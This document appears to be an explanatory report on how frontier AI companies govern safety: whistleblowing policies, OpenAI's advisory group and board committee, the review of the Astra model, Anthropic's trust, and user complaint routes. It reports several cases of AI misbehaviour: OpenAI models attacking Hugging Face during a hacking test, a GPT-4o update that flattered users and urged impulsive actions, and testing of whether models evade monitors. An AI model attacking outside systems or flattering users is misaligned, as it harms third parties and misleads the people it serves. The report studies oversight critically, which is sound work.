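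The three leading companies earned most of their points for measures in place before or around the time of a report, such as offering several reporting channels and specifically protecting people who report a breach of a safety framework. They did badly on handling reports once they arrive. For investigations, Google scored 3, OpenAI 2 and Anthropic 1. No company scored any points for acknowledging reports within seven days, allowing appeals or measuring whether its system works.

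Google's zero for acknowledgements is odd, given what the company claimed in the survey. FLI apparently gave little or no credit for deadlines it could not read, yet it gave Anthropic high marks on several features while Anthropic's policy was still secret. The scores therefore mix published rules with private assurances, and the 0.1 differences between the top three are not meaningful.

They are also out of date, because OpenAI has since set deadlines for acknowledging misconduct reports and updating the people who make them. If FLI awarded full marks for both, OpenAI's score for investigations would rise from 2 to about 6, and its overall average, which weights five groups of features equally, would rise from 4.8 to about 5.6. Full marks would be generous, though, because neither deadline covers AI safety concerns.

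AIWI assessed OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy against the EU's whistleblowing rules and best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, with help from legal scholars and an employment lawyer. It sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI's new 13-page policy significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much they influenced the new policy.

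AIWI's main remaining criticisms are that employees who disagree with the outcome cannot appeal or go directly to the SSC, that the policy has no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders, and that it does not establish that the promise of no retaliation is legally binding beyond what the law already requires. AIWI also found that the text omits several duties under California's SB 53, though it accepted that OpenAI might fulfil them in practice. AIWI's review was a preliminary reading of the policy, so it cannot show how Compliance treats an actual report.

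Other evidence suggests that a policy's score can be a poor guide to the quality of a company's whistleblowing system. Google had the highest average in FLI's analysis but ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*.

### Whether companies publish results

AIWI rates how open companies are about their internal systems for raising concerns. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy in enough detail for outsiders to assess it. It reaches Level 2 by also publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. None of the six companies it rated (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) had reached Level 2. The ratings still list Anthropic's now-public policy as unpublished,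 so they may not reflect other recent changes either.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing data on the use of its internal reporting channel. According to AIWI, it informally shared some of this information during a review of the RSP with METR. AIWI also considers Anthropic the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system. But the RSP requires Anthropic to give the quarterly figures to its board, not to the public, and does not require them in Risk Reports.

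Companies elsewhere often publish such figures. In a 2024 study that AIWI cites, 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This may reassure AI companies that worry a high number would look bad, though it is only a correlation, and well-run companies may simply both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Even so, a year without any hotline reports is not evidence that a company is well run.

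Readers would learn little about safety concerns from a total alone. For OpenAI, it would be more useful to know how many concerns Compliance closed because the right people had already decided the matter, how many it took to the SAG or the SSC, and how many of those changed a decision.

### Whether staff trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal system for raising concerns, and that some suspected a report would be useless or even a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned which staff had taken the whistleblowing training.

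AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to, how it found them or how many worked at each company. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers, so the findings can't be treated as representative of AI staff. They do describe a fear that written policies don't address well. OpenAI forbids the subtle retaliation that the respondent expected, but someone quietly left out of meetings will struggle to prove that it was retaliation.

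AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people for information about financial wrongdoing. Three quarters of those who received awards in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company, and 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had reported internally first. AIWI concludes that insiders have good reason to care whether internal channels are safe. It also notes that the National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, urges great caution about using them at all.

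The two percentages come from different groups, and award winners are an unusually successful minority, so the difference of about six times is not a reliable measure of how much reporting internally first raises the risk of retaliation. Part of the gap is also unavoidable, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figures are a reason to take legal advice before making a serious report, as AIWI recommends, but they do not show that the internal channels are badly run.

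One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to the group's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

Many employees seem to voice their biggest worries informally. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes what happened in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised the risks it and OpenAI were taking. A dozen employees of several AI companies told the newspaper that colleagues were discussing the dangers in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues.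 Six of the dozen said some workers were directly urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed.

These conversations may have had some effect. That same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, although he was also under public pressure. A hotline report would have been an awkward way to make the same demand, because building AI quickly is not misconduct and does not necessarily breach the RSP. OpenAI's Compliance team could truthfully answer that the right people had already decided how fast to go.

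## What safety councils and board committees review and decide

At OpenAI, the chief executive and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the non-profit's board decide whether to release a new frontier model. An engineer who questions the release may hear from Compliance that the right people have already decided. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) examines the evidence about each model and advises the chief executive, but it cannot stop a release. The SSC has that power, though its members are part-time directors who rely on the company for much of what they know.

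### How the Safety Advisory Group works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the SAG's members as company leaders but does not name them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members to renewable one-year terms. He also appoints the chair, who has the final say on the group's decisions.

The SAG deals with three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Under its framework, it looks for risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, so it can cover risks that are too small for the SAG's framework.

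OpenAI reviews a release under its Preparedness Framework when the release has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. This covers every frontier model the company plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only staff will use it. It can also cover an existing model if OpenAI changes how people may use it, for example by letting customers retrain it. In doubtful cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies.

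The group first receives a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests and anything that might affect how to interpret them. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguard addresses each possibility, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Under the framework, the SAG should keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

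The SAG also considers what other companies have released. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This makes some sense because withholding a capability does little good once anyone can get it elsewhere. But if several companies reason this way, each can use the others to justify relaxing its safeguards.

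The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the SAG, which the framework says cannot "filibuster", so the group can't delay a launch by refusing to finish its review.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for major releases, though it may redact or summarise them. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. If the group advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, OpenAI could publish his reasons without revealing that he had rejected the advice.

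### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee, and its other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

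The present powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee come from agreements the company made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and policy advocates critical of the conversion, sets out the terms. The committee belongs to the non-profit that controls the company. It oversees the company's safety and security practices and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.

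The agreements also provide for a contract that gives the SSC the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers. It presumably covers model releases, but it is less clear whether the committee would have to approve a risky experiment inside the company, or a change that made a chatbot more likely to encourage dangerous plans.

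The Preparedness Framework, which predates these agreements, describes a weaker committee. It gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but only the whole board can reverse a decision. An employee who read only the framework would not learn that the SSC can now stop a release itself.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

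This testimony shows that the SSC can affect a launch date, but not which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because executives may have respected the committee's authority or simply not minded short delays. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC has required changes or delayed models.

### How OpenAI reviewed Astra

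In 2026, OpenAI developed Astra, the first model to reach the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. Astra's review shows how the process works and where it came under strain.

OpenAI's early tests of Astra found large advances in programming and cybersecurity. On 7 August, the company made a preliminary assessment that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

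The SAG would normally decide here that the model had crossed the threshold, that it had not, or that more research was needed. OpenAI's actions looked most like the third option, except that it also tightened security while it gathered evidence. This was prudent, because a model that might be able to break out of its test environment is dangerous even before anyone has finished classifying it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

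The next step was harder because the framework did not specify any safeguards or security controls for a Critical model. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate ones. The company had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when it classified Astra.

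OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra, but in August it let some training and testing continue where that work met the new security requirements. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance. OpenAI could reply that it did specify them before resuming each piece of work, but in a different place. That may satisfy the purpose of the rule, but it gave the SAG no existing standard to apply. The people who wanted to keep developing the model worked for the same company that was deciding how much protection would be enough.

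Leadership then had to decide whether and how to release Astra, and the SSC could demand further safeguards or stop the release. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities first. Their findings could inform the decision, but the chief executive makes it under the framework.

OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical. In November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber that rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's developer rated as high severity. The SAG can consider limited access as a safeguard, and the value of this safeguard depends on how well OpenAI checks its customers.

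An engineer who disagreed with the handling of a model like Astra could intervene at several points.

| Stage | What comes out of it | What an employee who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A Capabilities Report for the SAG | Challenge the tests in ordinary research meetings before the report is final |
| SAG review | A recommendation, with the reasons on file | Ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive material |
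| Leadership decision | Approval, refusal or conditions | Go to Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| SSC oversight | Possibly an order to add safeguards or stop | Ask Compliance to pass the concern on, with no right to insist |

The summary is probably the most useful of these, because she could learn from it that the SAG never saw a worrying result or that leadership rejected the SAG's advice. But she has to ask for it, so she would need to know a review was under way.

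It would also help her to identify the part of the framework she thinks OpenAI has broken. Under the framework, the company promises to track and "appropriately investigate" reports of noncompliance, but a general safety concern gets no formal investigation. A report that staff skipped a required test is therefore harder to dismiss than a report that the model seems too dangerous.

### What changed after the Hugging Face attack

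In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyberattacks for the test. OpenAI said it would take its review of the incident to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) once the review was complete.

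A process that gathers reports before a launch comes too late when a model does harm during a test. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after repairing a server that the models had crashed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

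The most concrete change gives staff on duty more power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system for the company's most capable models. Simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity.

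When OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are paged about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This new rule makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

This monitoring should work much faster than a council, which could not read a report and reach a decision within an hour. It is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company under pressure to cut costs could be tempted to monitor less activity, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be well placed to ask about that.

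The revised Preparedness Framework that OpenAI promised in August should cover training as well as release. In September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the latest version was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical rating in November.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its safeguards into three stages: research, use inside the company and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The SAG may review these decisions, and the SSC oversees them. Adding reviews before internal use is an improvement, because the Hugging Face attack happened before any public release. The word "may" leaves unclear how many of the earlier decisions the SAG will see.

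OpenAI's governance framework says that the board of the company's Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks of its most powerful models for the purposes of EU rules. Company lawyers manage changes to the framework, and staff present important ones to both the Irish board and the SSC. The framework calls this "oversight" and does not say that either body must approve the text.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

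At Anthropic, one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), approves decisions about developing and releasing models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no equivalent power.

The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 required the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to decide together whether a model's capabilities and safeguards allowed a release. They worked from one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and could ask staff and outside experts to comment. Before going ahead with some of the more serious decisions, they had to share the papers with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need permission from either. Since February 2026, the policy has relied more on Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover its models as a whole.

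The board can overrule both executives through its ordinary authority to oversee the company and replace its chief executive. The outside reviewer who checks Anthropic's procedures about once a year has no say over releases.

Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Unlike OpenAI's SSC, they cannot halt a model themselves. If they thought the company was taking reckless risks, they could replace directors until the board acted. This could be a powerful way to correct a pattern of bad decisions, but it may be too slow to stop a model due out next week.

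The trustees choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't remove a critic by declining to reappoint them. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This power, which Anthropic calls a failsafe, protects the company if the trustees behave irresponsibly, but in an extreme case investors could also use it to weaken the Trust if it opposed them.

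### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has two safety councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, products and partnerships against Google's AI principles. In 2025, the company said its chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility co-chaired that council. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

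Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework let governance bodies like these block a model's general release. When a model reached a listed level of dangerous capability, its developers had to write a "safety case" arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable. An appropriate governance body had to find the case adequate before the general release. On paper, this is stronger than the SAG's power to recommend. But senior company figures lead both councils, so a refusal would still come from inside management.

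Microsoft reviews a broader range of products. Its Office of Responsible AI reviews "sensitive uses", meaning systems that could affect people's rights or opportunities or cause physical or psychological injury. Teams must report such projects, and the office can set conditions on them. A companion chatbot that might encourage the reservoir swim would fit these criteria much better than it fits OpenAI's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

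Microsoft's 2025 governance framework left the final decision on its most capable models to executive officers or their delegates, who received a recommendation and an assessment of the model before and after safeguards were applied. A committee of Microsoft's board oversees responsible AI as well as environmental and social policy, so it can't give all its attention to AI safety.

Meta and xAI described less structure in their 2025 frameworks. At Meta, specialists assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team could approve the model, ask for more information or require further safeguards. xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers. This makes clear who is accountable if nobody acts, but it doesn't require a second person or body to agree. Neither framework described a safety council with the power to stop the executives.

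### Panels that only advise, and users who want to complain

Some companies also consult panels of outside experts. In October 2025, OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members study subjects such as mental health and how technology affects children. They advise on what healthy chatbot use looks like, but OpenAI said it remains responsible for its decisions. Two months later, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, which it called an advisory group. The council is meant to bring cybersecurity practitioners into contact with OpenAI's teams, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025).

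These panels can improve a product. A psychologist might notice, where an engineer would not, that a warm reply to someone who doesn't care whether he lives is more dangerous than a cold one. The members of the well-being council are probably better qualified to assess the swimmer's conversation than anyone on the SAG. But OpenAI can change the chatbot without their agreement, and it can choose which questions to ask them.

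OpenAI and Anthropic do not direct users' complaints to the SAG, the SSC, the RSO or the Trust, and the well-being council has no complaints procedure. The main bodies at Google DeepMind and Microsoft also work from papers that staff prepare. A complaint can still become evidence in one of those papers if someone at the company recognises its importance.

Meta's Oversight Board is a partial exception. It accepts appeals from people who disagree with Meta's decisions about posts on its social networks. Its rulings on particular posts bind the company, but its broader policy recommendations do not. The board was designed for posts rather than private conversations with a chatbot, so it would be little help to the swimmer. But it selects only a small number of the appeals it receives, which shows that a company can let an outside body hear individual cases without asking it to read every complaint.

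### Whether reviewers answer to the people they check

Critics argue that these bodies are not independent because their members depend on the executives whose plans they review. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, points out that the company's two boards consist almost entirely of the same people, who are supposed to put the mission first in one role while seeking higher valuations in the other.

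The argument for inside reviewers is that they have the context OpenAI says such judgements need. An insider may know that a test used an outdated version of the model, or that the safeguard described in a report failed twice last month. An outside panel that met four times a year might never think to ask about either. OpenAI also points to its use of outside evaluators and to the SSC's oversight.

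This is a good argument for having insiders on the SAG, but it does not explain why the chief executive should control their appointments. OpenAI could give members longer terms or let the SSC approve their removal without losing any expertise. The rules for the main bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic differ considerably.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over a release | Main limit on its independence |
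|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | The chief executive or his delegate | Recommends | One-year terms, and leadership can bypass it |
| OpenAI's SSC | The non-profit's board | Can require safeguards or a halt | Most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic's RSO | Anthropic, from its own staff | Approves | Also helps run the company |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | None directly, but can change the board | A large majority of stockholders can alter its powers |

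The critics are right about the SAG. If a member advises against a launch that the chief executive wants, he can reject the advice and leave her out of the group when her term ends, without giving a reason. The framework does not say whether he could remove her sooner. Most members may give honest advice anyway, but the rules do not protect them if they do.

The SSC passes the test more easily, since Altman does not appoint its members and the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This makes the overlap between the boards less serious for safety than for decisions such as whether to sell shares. But outsiders can't observe what directors consider, and a director worried about revenue can almost always find a respectable argument that releasing a model serves the mission.

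The non-profit's strongest sanction is its power to remove the company's directors. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would be voting on their own removal. Two of the newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. This gives them another reason to want good relations with the company's management, though it doesn't prove that either has put business first.

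The two directors outside this overlap, Kolter and Christiano, serve on the SSC. That helps because the committee can halt a release on its own, without having to persuade the whole board to remove anyone. The agreements required a second non-profit-only director within a year, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The *Report Card* suggests that the timing, soon after the Hugging Face attack, may have had more to do with public relations than good governance.

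OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen Christiano if it only wanted a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment did not endorse the company's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Even if a company appoints a serious critic for the sake of its reputation, he can still vote independently.

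### What the committee can find out

A formally independent committee can still fail if it doesn't know enough. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help the SSC oversee the company. The agreements require the company to provide the staff and resources the non-profit reasonably needs, but the contract that sets these out is secret.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's non-profit and its public benefit corporation, testified that the corporation is the part that "ensures safety", and called the non-profit a grantmaking organisation. That description is strange because the non-profit's committee can stop a release. He may have been speaking loosely, since he was answering a question about whether the non-profit employed AI safety researchers.

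Five directors with other jobs can't rerun the tests on a new model. They have to choose which parts of a report to question, and they can easily miss a problem that the report leaves out. Two or three technical staff who worked only for the SSC could speak to engineers, check the underlying results and tell the committee what management had omitted. Worried employees could also talk to these staff, who would not report to the chief executive.

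A committee's decisions also depend on the people who prepare its papers. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the newspaper is right, the specialists may have less influence than they had as one team, but a reorganisation alone does not show that the risk assessments have become worse.

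David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, has since resigned from OpenAI. He described its culture as "broken" in an article quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He objected to the company relying on releasing systems and learning from the failures, and argued that it should work more like a nuclear power plant, with layers of protection so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. His criticism applies even to an entirely independent SSC, which could still approve dangerous models if it accepted some failures as a normal way to learn.

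### Outside assessors and the White House accord

Independent assessors could reduce the SSC's dependence on management. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Among other things, they examine whether its models behave as their developers intend (alignment) and the systems that monitor the models.

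In the clearest example, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that difficult tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine unreleased models, training data and conversations with researchers, and plans to publish two reports.

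OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

These terms work fairly well for testing a technical claim, since Apollo can often check it in data. They work less well for finding out whether managers pressed staff to approve a launch, because the best evidence may be what three employees say in private, which OpenAI could decline to confirm.

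In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead gives each group the access that OpenAI thinks its assignment requires. The company presents the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord.

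President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

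The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no penalty. The board committee promised in the accord adds little at OpenAI, which already has one with the power to stop a release. Such a committee could matter more at xAI, whose 2025 framework relied on individual risk owners, but its effect would depend largely on whether it included people from outside management and could stop a model without the chief executive's consent.

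AI auditors, like financial auditors, depend on their clients for access and fees. But financial auditors work to standards that the client didn't write, and investors can sue if an audit is negligent. AI auditors do not yet have comparable standards. If a company can choose its auditor, set the scope of the audit and decline to renew the contract after a critical report, the auditor is in much the same position as a member of the SAG. Letting a board committee hire and dismiss the auditor would help, provided the committee's members did not owe their seats to the chief executive.

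## How governance review differs from support, and how a complaint crosses over

The swimmer could write to OpenAI's help desk repeatedly without his complaint reaching the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The table compares the four main routes, mostly as OpenAI describes them.

| | Support | Account enforcement | Employee reporting | Governance review |
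|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any user | Software, staff or a person who reports content; the affected user can appeal | Employees and contractors | The company, usually because it plans a release or staff refer a concern |
| Question asked | How can we solve this user's problem? | Did this account break the rules? | Did someone commit misconduct, or are the right people deciding a safety matter? | Is this model, safeguard or policy sound? |
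| Who decides | A virtual assistant or support agent | Automated systems and human reviewers | Investigators, or Compliance with experts | The chief executive, whom the SAG advises; the SSC can require safeguards or a halt |
| Deadline | None in general; a ten-business-day target for UK complaints | None in general; the same UK target for appeals | For misconduct, acknowledgement in two business days and an update in 30 days; none for safety concerns | None published |
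| Possible outcomes | An answer, a refund or a closed ticket | Dismissal, a warning, a suspension, a ban, a reversal or a police referral | Discipline, referral upwards or no further action | Release, more tests, stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt |
| What the reporter hears | A reply, often automated | A notice to the account holder; perhaps nothing to the person who reported | The outcome, as far as OpenAI thinks appropriate | Nothing directly, though staff can ask for a summary |

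Members of the public can't file an employee report or start a governance review. Staff also get more encouragement to speak up. OpenAI tells employees to report possible misconduct even if they aren't sure it qualifies, while a user has to pick a category from a menu.

### Why a user can't demand a review

OpenAI and Anthropic give users no right to have a safety council consider a complaint. Where the EU's Digital Services Act applies, a user can make a platform reconsider its decision about an account or a post, but not how it trained a model.

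The companies have good practical reasons for this. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026. A committee that spent one minute on each would need more than 6,600 hours, not counting complaints about what Claude wrote. Staff also can't learn much about a model from a single transcript. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so staff would have to rerun the swimmer's conversation many times to learn whether the model often encourages dangerous plans or did so once.

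Support and governance review also have different remedies. A support agent can apologise to one man, but a council that makes the chatbot more cautious changes it for everybody, including an experienced open-water swimmer who wants help with a training plan.

All of this justifies filtering complaints, but not leaving users unable to find out whether anyone applied the filter. OpenAI could keep the decision with its staff and still tell the swimmer whether someone had assessed his complaint as a possible fault in the model, and why they took it no further.

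### When one complaint is serious enough

A single complaint can be enough to prompt a governance review if the potential harm is grave. OpenAI's incident response plan covers events that come to light through users' feedback. Once an event enters the plan, response teams assess its cause, scope and impact and try to contain it, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The weak point comes earlier, when a support agent or software has to identify a complaint as more than a report of a bad answer.

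One control in ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI systems, calls for a process for reporting concerns about an organisation's role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. The guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with the power to investigate, timely escalation to management and protection from reprisals. This channel is mainly for employees and contractors, but another control calls for a way for outsiders to report a system's adverse impacts.

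The standard sets no deadline for answering either group, and a company can omit a control if it justifies doing so. A certified company could therefore offer the swimmer a proper reporting channel and still let an automated assistant close his ticket.

US rules for medical devices are much stricter. A manufacturer must record complaints, including those it receives by phone, and check whether each one describes an event it must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If it decides not to investigate a complaint, it must record why. It generally has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of the event, so any time the complaint then spends with a junior agent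 counts toward the deadline.

These rules don't normally cover general-purpose chatbots, but if they applied to the reservoir case, the company would log the complaint and a trained reviewer would see that nobody was hurt. She would then have to consider whether the chatbot had malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The FDA counts a failure to perform as intended as a malfunction, and under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should not flatter users, so praising the courage of a man who doesn't much care whether he survives could well qualify. If the reviewer disagreed, she would have to write down her reasons, and an FDA inspector could later read them.

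The main drawback is volume. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and many contain too little information to show whether the device was at fault. A chatbot company would also struggle to define "as intended" for a product that can discuss almost anything. But it could adopt the screening step without the duty to report. Software could check every complaint for signs of death, serious injury or a fault likely to cause either, and a person could read the complaints it flagged.

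### When many users have the same problem

A complaint too mild to count on its own can still matter if many people make it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search past conversations for points where a user's mood worsened and to judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause. The models then group the results by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain departures from the Model Spec.

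This method can find faults that nobody has reported, but it covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It would probably also miss the reservoir conversation, because the swimmer was happy with ChatGPT's answers until he was in the water. OpenAI misjudged an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 for much the same reason, since people rarely sound upset when they are flattered.

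### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A week later, the company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Users had favoured this behaviour in two ways. The first was through training, in which the company scores a model's responses using several "reward signals" and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

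OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested they liked it. The company's automated tests generally looked good too, but none of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse of a model.

Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch noticed that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

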